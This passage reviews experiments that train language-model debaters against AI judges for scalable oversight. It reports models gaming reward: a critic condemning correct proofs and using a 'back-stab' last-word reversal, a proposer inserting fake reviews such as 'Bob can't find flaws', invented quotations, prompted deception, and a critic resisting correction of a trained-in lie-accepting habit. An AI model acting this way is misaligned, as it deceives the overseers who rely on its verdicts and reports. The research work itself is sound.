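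In separate tests, the experimenters kept training the judge on the evidence that the agents selected, so it could learn that the cells were not a random sample. When this judge also saw the class that the agent had named, debate lost its large advantage over consultancy. Consultancy reached 94.4% on handwritten digits, and the best debate version reached 94.1%. On whitened clothing, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%.

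This suggests that debate and retraining can protect a judge from some of the same exploits. The comparison is limited because the retrained judges had a different design, their agents searched only a sample of the possible plays, and the experimenters varied the pressure only against the frozen judge. Random cells are also unusually good evidence in this task. Four random lines from a story would rarely help a judge answer a question about its plot, so averaging might be a much weaker defence on such questions.

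### Strategies that selection misses

The image agents could examine every available move. Best-of-n with a language model examines only the outputs that the model happens to write. If a strategy appears with probability p in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is never more than np. Suppose a debater has a trick that always fools the judge but uses it in only one argument in 100,000. At best-of-16, the trick is available 0.016% of the time. The experimenter would need about 69,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it once. The measured accuracy at n = 16 would be almost the same whether or not the trick existed.

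Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using the trick in any one argument, a training run that samples 100,000 arguments has about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. If later updates doubled the trick's probability 16 times, the model would use it in about two-thirds of its arguments.

The gap between selection and training matters especially for deception with the models in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters had previously been trained to be honest, which may have weakened the dishonest side, and Khan and colleagues saw dishonest debaters concede. Selection can discard those concessions and keep the best of the remaining lies, but it can't make the model generate a rare kind of lie more often. A strategy that appears once in 5,000 arguments would affect fewer than 1% of best-of-32 choices, even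 if it won every time.

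## Debaters fine-tuned for one or two iterations

The first experiments to train the debaters' weights were short and used only questions about a story hidden from the judge. Judges became more accurate in both main experiments. The improvement in the first came from training the judge, while in the second, training the debaters raised accuracy by four percentage points.

### Anthropic's one-speech debates

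In 2023 Anthropic trained versions of its Claude 2 model to debate two-answer questions from QuALITY. Each debater gave a single speech without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. A dishonest debater therefore never had to answer an objection. As in Khan and colleagues' debates, a program checked quotations from the story and marked the genuine ones for the judge.

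The Anthropic team strengthened the debaters with best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the reward was the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the judge's logits are 2.0 for answer A and 0.5 for answer B, the judge gives A a probability of 82%, so the speech for A gets a reward of 1.5 and the speech for B gets −1.5. Both methods raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and combining them raised the ratings further.

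In early runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned a formula that persuaded the judge, a mild case of judge hacking. When defending a wrong answer, it first granted that the right one might look correct at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured its own. The formula stopped being a problem after the team began training the judge alongside the debater, using the correct answers to the training questions.

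Training also made the judge more accurate on 500 held-out questions. The figures below are averages over debaters of different strengths. The "blind" judge had the same training but never saw speeches.

| Training steps | Accuracy of the judge | Accuracy of the blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge did not improve, so the other judge must have learned something about the speeches. It may have learned to weigh evidence better, and it may also have learned tells, such as the debater's formula for wrong answers. These accuracy figures can't separate the two.

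However, stronger debaters did not clearly make any given judge more accurate, which is why Arnesen and colleagues write that earlier debate training had failed to show a significant increase in accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2024 study of weak judges, call the same results promising. The two readings are compatible because Kenton and colleagues are describing the whole project, including the judge's training.

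The same debater argued both sides of each test debate, so a flat trend means the dishonest side gained about as much from training as the honest side did. When the debaters were unequal, judge accuracy depended heavily on the difference in Elo rating between the honest and dishonest debaters, although the judge from step 50 was less easily swayed than the untrained one.

One published debate shows how a dishonest debater can use genuine evidence. The question is whether a character called Dan took his companion to a time machine factory or to a prison, and the correct answer is the prison. The strongest debater, defending the factory, quoted three genuine passages, including one in which Dan looks up the factory's address. The speech for the prison included the decisive line, in which Dan remarks that this is where they "do time", but the program marked that quotation as unverified. The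 check was strict enough to reject harmless copying errors, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations, so in this debate the safeguard worked against the honest side.

### Training on branching debates

Arnesen and colleagues, at New York University, ran debates with two turns. Both sides wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, then read them and wrote replies. The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. Of these, 564 came from debates between people, and the rest came from the GPT-4-Turbo debater that Khan and colleagues had strengthened with best-of-32.

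The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies. Arnesen and colleagues wanted it to be calibrated, meaning right about 70% of the time when it was 70% confident, because its confidence would serve as the reward. They also wanted to reduce its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. In the team's earlier trials, the ordinary model's error rate rose by 10 percentage points when the dishonest speech began and ended by restating the question with its own answer. Fine-tuning removed that weakness. The judge then received no further training, and it never trained on speeches by the Llama debaters.

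To produce training data, the experimenters used "branching rollouts", which work as follows:

1. They pick one of the two debaters as the target.
2. The target writes two alternative opening speeches, and its opponent writes one. This creates two versions of the debate.
3. In each version, the target writes two alternative second speeches, which makes four complete debates.
4. The judge reads all four and reports its confidence in the target's answer.

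A second speech's score is the judge's confidence at the end of its debate. An opening speech's score is the average confidence over the two debates that contain it, so an opening that leads to confidences of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.6. Each set of branches yields three pairs of speeches to compare, one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches. Repeating this for both sides of 1,252 questions gives 7,512 pairs in each iteration.

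These scores do not depend on whether an answer is true. Both sides of each question contributed equally to the training, so the debater practised defending wrong answers as often as right ones.

### The modified preference loss

Let y₀ and y₁ be two speeches for the same side, with scores C₀ and C₁. The scores set a target for how strongly the model should prefer y₀:

P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

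The model's own preference comes from how far training has changed the probability of each speech. With π_θ for the probability under the model in training and π_ref for the probability under the starting model, it is

P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))]).

Training then minimises

−P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ) + αS.

The first two terms are the cross-entropy between P and P_θ, which is smallest when the two are equal. S is an ordinary imitation loss on the higher-scoring speech, which discourages the model from making both speeches less likely. The paper prints this term as the speech's probability with a plus sign, which would have the opposite effect to the one stated. For debate, γ was 7, β was 0.5 and α was 0.005.

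For openings X and Y, the scores differ by 0.1, so P = σ(0.7), or about 0.67. Standard DPO would set the target at 1 for any pair, however slight the judge's preference. Ignoring the small imitation term, the modified loss for this pair is lowest when the quantity in square brackets is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. At that point, the ratio of X's probability to Y's is about four times what it was at the start, and raising it further would increase the loss. In a one-iteration trial, debaters trained with the modified loss beat both the supervised model and a debater trained with standard DPO.

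The full experiment had two iterations. After the first, the experimenters sampled new debates from the improved debater, added the new pairs to the old ones, and trained again from the supervised model.

### Debaters helped the judge, consultants did not

The experimenters tested checkpoints on 433 questions. The implied win rate against the average debater in the tournament was 31% for the supervised model and 67% for the fully trained one. In direct matches, the fully trained model beat the supervised one 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy was four percentage points higher when the fully trained model debated itself than when the supervised model did.

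Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million for this gain. Four points on 433 questions is about 17 verdicts, too few to produce such a small p-value if the judge ruled once per question for each model. The calculation presumably pools repeated debates or several checkpoints. Such pooling makes chance a less likely explanation for the gain on these questions, but the effect is small and comes from a single set of stories.

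Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with the supervised consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about 50% of the time, yet its accuracy showed no clear trend. These figures make it possible to estimate how the dishonest consultants fared, which the paper doesn't report separately. Half the consultants defend wrong answers, so if W is the consultants' win rate and A is judge accuracy,

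false acceptance rate = W − A + 0.5.

If accuracy stayed near its average of 68%, the judge accepted about 18% of wrong answers before training and 32% after it. Dishonest consultants therefore persuaded this judge much more often. Its overall accuracy hardly changed because its acceptance of right answers rose by the same amount, from 54% to 68%.

There is no equivalent estimate for debaters of how well each side would do against an unchanged opponent. The dishonest side's share of wins in self-play fell by four points, but its opponent was equally trained, so the dishonest debater may still have improved in absolute terms. The tournament did match trained debaters against untrained ones, but each pair debated every question twice with the sides swapped, and the judge's average confidence across both debates decided the winner. A win rate of 82.5% therefore combines skill at defending right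 answers with skill at defending wrong ones.

The experimenters also divided the questions by difficulty. They had the supervised debater choose which answer to defend and called a question easy if it chose the right one, which it did 66% of the time. The table gives judge accuracy averaged over checkpoints. In "ensembled consultancy", the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately and the experimenters average the two results.

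| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Nearly all of debate's advantage over double consultancy comes from the hard questions, where the model would have preferred to defend the wrong answer. A developer most needs a judge to disagree with the model on these questions. Accuracy rose with debater skill on both easy and hard questions.

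### More quotations, and some false accusations

The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the supervised model did. The fully trained consultant used 70% fewer quotations than its supervised version, although this difference was barely significant because the results varied so much. Almost all (98%) of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. In one published example, the second speech is almost a copy of the first, with its quotations in ordinary quotation marks instead of the special tags that mark verified text.

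The experimenters also tested the players on a GPT-4o judge that had not been fine-tuned, to check whether they had learned tricks that worked only on the training judge. Across checkpoints, the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for consultants, so part of what made the consultants persuasive was specific to the training judge. The debaters' high correlation is good evidence that they were not exploiting a quirk of one fine-tuned model. It is weaker evidence against judge hacking in general, because both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses.

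Quoting more didn't make the debaters more honest. In another published debate, the question is whether a man wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The trained debater arguing for the first answer claims in its opening speech, before it has seen the opponent's speech, that a quotation from the opponent does not appear in the story. In its second speech it repeats the accusation, then quotes the disputed line itself, with a tag showing that the line is genuine. The debater making this false accusation seems to have the right answer, since the man's rehearsed proposals are all explicitly temporary.

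Its opponent argues for a permanent marriage by quoting the man's plan to say that he needs a wife "for at least a year or two". A judge who reads those words can see that they support the other side. The example suggests a simple explanation for the rise in accuracy. If winning requires more genuine quotations, both debaters will reveal more of the story, and some of what the dishonest one reveals will count against it. This would have little effect on tasks where the judge can already see everything the debaters can.

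### Little sign of refutation

The averages suggest that refutation, which Irving and colleagues were counting on, did little to improve the judge's accuracy. The judge was only two points less accurate in double consultancy, where neither side can reply to the other, than in debate. Arnesen and colleagues also trained separate debaters to give one speech each, which rules out direct replies, and the judge was as accurate on those debates as on the two-turn ones.

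Other explanations account for more of the difference between formats. Averaging separate assessments of both sides raised accuracy from 68% to 72%, perhaps because the right answer often has better evidence. Letting the judge compare the two sides directly raised it to 75%. The remaining two percentage points could come from replies or from what debaters learn in training.

The one-turn experiment helps separate these. With one speech each, a debate and a double consultancy look identical to the judge, and the models differ only in how they were trained. Debaters earned reward when the judge preferred their speech to an opponent's, and consultants when the judge believed their speech on its own. The judge was equally accurate with both kinds of model at the start. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint,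 though the difference from the final consultancy checkpoint was not statistically significant. Training against an opponent may therefore discourage empty arguments, even if nobody rebuts them.

The team's earlier trials with one-turn debates are a reason for caution. They used different open models, strengthened with best-of-n as well as DPO. Judge accuracy again rose with debater skill, but it rose almost identically in double consultancy, and the small overall difference between the formats could easily have been due to chance.

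*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post on code and logic problems, also found that replies added little at test time. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals left the judge's scores essentially unchanged. The post does not conclude that rebuttals are useless in training. They could still help there, since a debater that expects a reply may avoid claims that are easy to refute.

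### A trend within one iteration

All the checkpoints behind the rise in judge accuracy come from the second iteration. The first is the supervised model, because the second iteration restarted from it, and the last is the same model after training on the pairs from both iterations. Arnesen and colleagues do not compare judge accuracy at the end of the first iteration with accuracy at the end of the second. Their results show that verdicts became more accurate as the debaters trained more on a fixed collection of speeches, but they can't show whether collecting a second set of debates helped or hurt accuracy.

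The fixed collection also limited the contest between the two sides. In DPO, the model learns from speeches that it or an earlier version wrote and the judge has already scored. If a dishonest debater had discovered a new trick during the second iteration, it would not have earned any reward for it or met an opponent that had learned to answer it. Either would have required sampling a third set of debates. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only once training has converged, and a single refresh of the data is far from convergence.

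Arnesen and colleagues are cautious about extending their result, because stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments, and a judge who only lacks the text may be a poor stand-in for one who reasons less well than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues changed several of these conditions at once in their 2026 experiments on mathematics, which used reinforcement learning and no assigned answers.

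## Debaters trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen judge

In 2026, Wells and colleagues, who used open models, and Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind each published reinforcement-learning experiments on mathematics debates. In both sets of experiments, a proposer solves a problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a frozen judge decides whether it is correct. Nobody assigns the proposer a wrong answer, so it becomes dishonest only if persuasive wrong solutions earn reward. The critic has a stronger reason to mislead, because it earns reward even when the judge rejects a correct solution.

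In both experiments, solutions became more accurate, but critics also learned to mislead the judge. The damage depended heavily on how good the judge was and how much the critic could write.

### Harsh critiques and late reversals

Wells and colleagues used the harder questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The proposer and critic were both Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In the short protocol, the critic responded once to the solution. In the longer one, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic replied. Each piece of text, including the players' private reasoning, was limited to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

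Each training step consisted of eight debates on each of 64 questions, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250. Wells and colleagues compared the two debate protocols with two ways of training a proposer without a critic. One, called consultancy, rewarded the proposer based on the judge's verdict. The other rewarded it for matching the known answer, which should give roughly the best result that training can achieve.

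With the Llama judge, solutions became more accurate under both debate protocols than under consultancy, but less accurate than with known answers. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, all four methods gave similar results because that judge classified solutions almost perfectly from the start.

The judge's verdicts got worse even as the solutions improved. In the longer protocol with the Llama judge, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct solutions over time, but the increase was slower and smaller.

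The transcripts show that the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whatever its merits, often calling the proof incomplete or insufficient. In the longer protocol, it also learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this the "back-stab" strategy.

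Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic gains only from rejections and speaks last. Possible fixes include penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, and having both players write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would make the protocol robust or whether the critic would find a subtler exploit each time.

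The results come from one random seed. Wells and colleagues also worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, so debate's advantage in accuracy is weak evidence that it works better than consultancy. The evidence for judge hacking is stronger, because the hacking appeared with both judges and the tactics are clear in the transcripts.

### How solutions can improve while verdicts get worse

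It may seem odd that a proposer keeps learning mathematics from a judge that rejects much of its correct work. But the training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for the same question. The proposer can therefore lose most of its debates and still learn, as long as correct solutions lose less often than incorrect ones. These invented figures assume that half the solutions are correct:

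| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | Advantage of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60 points |
| Harsh | 40% | 10% | 65% | 30 points |
| Unbeatable | 0% | 0% | 50% | None |

Against the harsh critic, the judge is much less accurate, but a correct solution still has four times the chance of an incorrect one. Against the unbeatable critic, the proposer earns nothing no matter what it writes, so it has nothing to learn from. The run by Wells and colleagues presumably stayed closer to the middle row, but a longer run might have moved towards the last row.

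Whether the critic's dishonesty matters in itself depends on what the developer wants from debate. In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated attorney, who argues one side as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. They would deploy only the model that writes the solutions, and on this view the critic may lie as long as its attacks improve the solutions.

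### Training with and without a critic

In the Google DeepMind experiment, one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, it solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. Alice's accuracy began slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

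Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when the judge's Matthews coefficient, which measures its agreement with the truth, falls during training. The coefficient can detect a judge becoming either too lenient or too harsh.

Without Bob as an opponent, Alice soon learned to hack the judge. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient declined steadily. Zhou also found judge hacking without an opponent. About 90% of Alice's solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or by Bob by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the same run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

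One published solution concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters in numerical order over the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain, but the correct answer is 704. She wrongly assumed that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch, when the secretary may have typed it before lunch or the boss may add it partway through the afternoon.

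Alice then added favourable reviews to her solution, including "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", although this version of the game had no Bob. The judge repeated her steps and accepted the answer.

Tricks like these carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller for a model rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

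With Bob in the game, the judge's Matthews coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy remained near its peak instead of collapsing. Late in training, her solutions no longer showed the impersonation seen without a critic. She still relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

### The size of the gain

Debate also raised peak accuracy, but only by about two percentage points:

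| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% | 71.74% | 3 |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74% | 73.69% | 4 |
| Known answers | 77.30% | 75.85% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues express the gain as a share of the distance between training with the judge alone and training with known answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

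This percentage is less certain than the gain, because the top of the range comes from a single run. If the true peak with known answers were 75.85%, the same gain would recover 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident. The calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent, even though they tend to succeed or fail together.

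They consider it more important that accuracy stayed high after the peak. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't pick the best moment to stop training. If accuracy stays near its peak, the choice of when to stop matters much less.

Some of this stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two players stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value and used only half of each batch to train Alice. At any given step, Alice had therefore faced much less pressure to exploit the judge than in the runs without Bob. Training Alice alone at the lower rate, and for longer, would show how much the slower training mattered.

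### What the critic learned

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when his prompt called him an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. Another version of the prompt told him to present the strongest case against Alice. After training, Bob behaved the same way under both prompts because the rewards were the same.

Bob's critiques mixed real and made-up objections. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She found a lower limit for one of its terms and assumed that the term could reach it, which gave an answer of about 15.86. Bob correctly pointed out that no allowed values of the variables reach that limit. The true minimum is about 15.97, and the judge rejected Alice's solution.

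In another debate, Alice correctly found the two values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. Bob claimed she had contradicted herself in handling the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. Bob also habitually complained about ambiguous wording. These complaints, too, tended to win a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

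An inability to recognise correct solutions probably doesn't fully explain Bob's refusal to concede. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, using the known answers, and he learned to do this reasonably well. When they then rewarded him for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether by attacking or supporting Alice, he improved only slowly. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or its verdicts may have been hard to change.

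Misleading the judge was much easier in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of critiques. Bob wrote longer and longer ones and was soon winning on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed as a result. Against this judge, long false critiques seem to have been easier to learn than convincing honest ones, but the case for debate requires the opposite.

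The remedy was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalise Bob for exceeding the limit, while leaving his private reasoning unlimited. Results were similar at all three limits, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and could occasionally dominate the game. Such limits may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training with current models and protocols, unless something restricts the players.

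### Weaker judges and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues tested how much the result depended on the judge by repeating the experiment with a weakened version of it. This version could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under 50 words, so it probably could not solve the problems itself.

Bob then relied mainly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and emphasised his accusations in bold and capital letters. His valid criticisms were mostly of simple copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, and its Matthews coefficient was much less stable than the standard judge's, but training without Bob was worse.

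Alice's accuracy and the judge's Matthews coefficient both held up best when Alice could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With a rebuttal, Alice's accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched her accuracy under the standard judge without a rebuttal. The weakened judge's Matthews coefficient also declined at about the same rate as the standard judge's, though it started lower.

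This comparison is more convincing than the one between Alice alone and Alice with Bob, because both versions had two players and presumably the same reduced learning rate. It also shows a benefit that *When does debate help a weak judge?* did not find in its tests without training.

In her rebuttals, Alice also began to use capital letters and accuse Bob, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without a rebuttal. In one published debate, Bob told the judge to look carefully at Alice's calculus without naming an error. Alice explained why that step was correct, and the judge accepted her solution. A rebuttal may help simply by making empty attacks less effective. With the standard judge, which already resisted most of Bob's bluffs, adding a rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary experiments.

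### When the prompt asks for deception

Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing the players to deceive. They told Alice to solve the problem in private, then write a convincing solution with a subtle mistake and a wrong final answer. Kirchner and colleagues gave their sneaky prover a similar instruction but also rewarded it for being wrong, whereas Alice was rewarded only for convincing the judge.

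At first, Alice followed the instruction to give a wrong answer clumsily. In one debate early in training, she showed that her method gave no solution and then answered 1,024 anyway. In others, she revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, she began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly. Her peak accuracy was close to that of an Alice with the normal prompt, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues think that being right was an easier way to win.

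Without a critic, Alice learned to disregard the instruction to be honest over roughly the first 20% of training, then began to hack the judge as before. The judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic, as it had under the normal prompt.

Training did not correct a dishonest Bob in the same way. In one run with the weakened judge, both players were prompted to be deceptive, and Bob was instructed to argue for whichever verdict was wrong. He invented arithmetic errors and bluffed often throughout training because the judge kept believing him. The judge's verdicts were worse than with a normally prompted Bob, although Alice reached about the same accuracy.

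The contrast follows from the rewards. Reinforcement learning discouraged wrong answers because they usually lost Alice votes, but it did not discourage bluffs, which won Bob votes. Kenton and colleagues regard prompted deception as a mild test and have not tried the experiment on a model that learned deceptive behaviour in earlier training.

### Whether the players stopped improving

A steady win rate in self-play can hide improvement by both players, so Kenton and colleagues tested each checkpoint of Alice and Bob against opponents from the same point in training, 5% of the run earlier and 5% later. They did this for one version of the training, which allowed critiques of up to 100 words.

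Later versions of Alice won more often against a given Bob until about 40% of the way through training, but did not improve consistently after that. Alice's accuracy levelled off at about the same point. Bob's progress against a given Alice stopped earlier, at about 25% of the way through training. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles in which a player abandons a strategy and later returns to it.

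This suggests that the contest had mostly stabilized, at least with these word limits. But versions only 5% apart may differ too little to reveal slow progress. If Bob improved slightly in each interval, every match could look even while the last Bob was considerably better than the one from the middle of training. Matches between those two Bobs' opponents, or between widely separated versions of Alice and Bob, would be more informative. A plateau also means only that this training procedure stopped finding better strategies. The earlier runs without word limits show that a much more successful strategy existed.

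A few preliminary results suggest that the critic needs to train alongside the proposer. When Kenton and colleagues used a fixed critic, the results were no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse. Gould and colleagues had found no clear benefit from strengthening a critic through best-of-n selection. The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic works at first but fails once the proposer learns to get past it. Best-of-n selection can't show this failure because it treats each question separately.

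### Why the two experiments differ

Wells and colleagues report that judge hacking got worse under debate, while Kenton and colleagues report that debate reduced it. Some of the disagreement comes from what each group compared. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training against a judge alone, where the main problem was a proposer that fooled the judge. The most striking problem for Wells and colleagues was a critic that did so. The conditions also differed in several ways:

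| Condition | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Room for improvement at the start | Little | Considerable |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No limit for the critic |
| Critic's visible text | Up to 768 tokens per speech | 50 to 150 words |
| Judge | Llama-3.1-8B, or the same model as the debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, normal or weakened |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer where there was a rebuttal |
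| Main change in the judge | Rejected more correct solutions | Stayed reliable for longer than without a critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the first two rows. In their view, Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions, so Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. An overly easy task may well encourage false critiques. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic has a real error to report in only one debate out of ten and can earn a reward in the other nine only by raising a false objection. If 65% are correct, an honest critic can win more than a third of the debates.

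Short reasoning could have a similar effect, because finding a real mistake takes more work than declaring a proof incomplete. Neither group tested these explanations by varying only the difficulty or only the reasoning limit.

The evidence that the word limits and the judge mattered is stronger. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic came to dominate when they removed the limits, and a speech of 768 tokens is several times longer than their longest critique. Both groups also varied the judge within their experiments and found that a weaker one failed faster. These two conditions could explain much of the difference, since Wells and colleagues combined long critiques with a weak judge.

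*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, in tests without training, a critic improved verdicts on three of five combinations of models and tasks. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of simply accepting them. These conditions offer another way to think about the judge. When Qwen3-30B judged copies of itself, the critic had little knowledge to add. Llama-3.1-8B had more to gain from a critic but seems to have believed what it was told. Flash Lite often checked the mathematics for itself, at least until Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning.

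### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to remove the incentive for obfuscated arguments, was much less successful in a trial by Guan and Hou (2026). In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, they trained small Llama models on the QuALITY reading questions. The prover, Alice, broke a claim about the answer into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, estimated their probabilities. Two larger commercial models settled the final claims in place of a human.

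Bob trained in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, much as the theory recommends. His training minimised the Brier score, the average of

(y − p)²,

where p is the probability he gave to a subclaim and y is 1 if the larger models called it true and 0 if they called it false. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, and perfect predictions give 0. Alice's training rewarded her for exposing Bob's errors and for reaching correct answers.

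After about 100 iterations, neither player had learned much. Bob's score fluctuated widely without clear improvement, and his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her behaviour barely changed from the original model's, as measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same outputs. In a sample debate, her subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better than the main one with 1 billion.

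Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what reinforcement learning can find. Their results show that good incentives in theory are not enough to make training work. Their claim that the problem is structural is harder to accept, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the larger models' verdicts were noisy. They also write in the abstract that the players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit them much.

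The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether obfuscation becomes more effective with training. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, and they suggest finding reliable ways to check subclaims and training Bob to make accurate estimates before the two players compete. The experiment also departed from the theoretical game by training Bob directly on truth labels instead of giving him the reverse of Alice's payoff. He failed to improve despite this advantage, which he would not have on questions whose answers nobody knows.

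### A frozen liar and a judge of known strength

In most of these experiments, several things change at once. Brown, Kirch and colleagues isolated the critic in a 2026 experiment by freezing the liar and setting the judge's reliability. The liar answered multiple-choice exam questions, truthfully on half and falsely on the other half. The critic, Llama-3.1-8B, had to say whether it agreed with the liar's answer. It trained only on questions it could answer correctly alone, so a failure to catch a lie was not due to ignorance.

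Brown and colleagues studied exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying the behaviour that training would reward, so training cannot reinforce it. They first fine-tuned the critic to accept whatever the liar said about health, then used reinforcement learning to try to undo the habit. The judge normally gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. But if the critic accepted a lie about health, the judge withheld the reward only with probability c, so accepting the lie earned 1 − c on average, while catching it always earned 1.

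Catching lies was the best policy at every value of c, but with a weak judge the critic gained little reward by changing. With c = 0.1, accepting a lie still earned 0.9 on average. The weaker the judge, the further this critic lagged behind one without the bad habit. Training with real language models as judges worked about as well as training with artificial judges that caught the same share of lies, or slightly worse. Lowering c both weakens the penalty and makes the reward noisier, and the experiment can't fully separate these effects.

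Training corrected the critic's bad habit slowly, even with a perfect judge. The critic caught 8% of lies about health at the start. In the last three tests of a 6,380-step run, it caught 58%, 64% and then 74%, so it was probably still improving when the run ended. An otherwise identical critic without the habit had levelled off near 90% much earlier. Each test contained only about 54 lies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a much shorter run would clearly have made the liar look harder to catch than it was.

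In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained both debaters through self-play, using the same Qwen model as Wells and colleagues. They started from a version fine-tuned to give wrong answers on every subject. During training, the prompt told both debaters to keep answering health questions wrongly but to answer all others normally. Accuracy on other subjects recovered towards the original model's level, but accuracy on health recovered much more slowly, especially in longer debates.

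The players were not colluding successfully, since they agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others, and the judges usually penalised their attempts to answer wrongly. The explanation seems to be that improvement on other subjects stopped carrying over to health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. When Brown and colleagues raised that share to half, accuracy recovered equally fast on health and other questions. When they removed health questions from training, accuracy on health barely improved. Without the instruction to answer wrongly, improvement on other subjects carried over to health almost perfectly.

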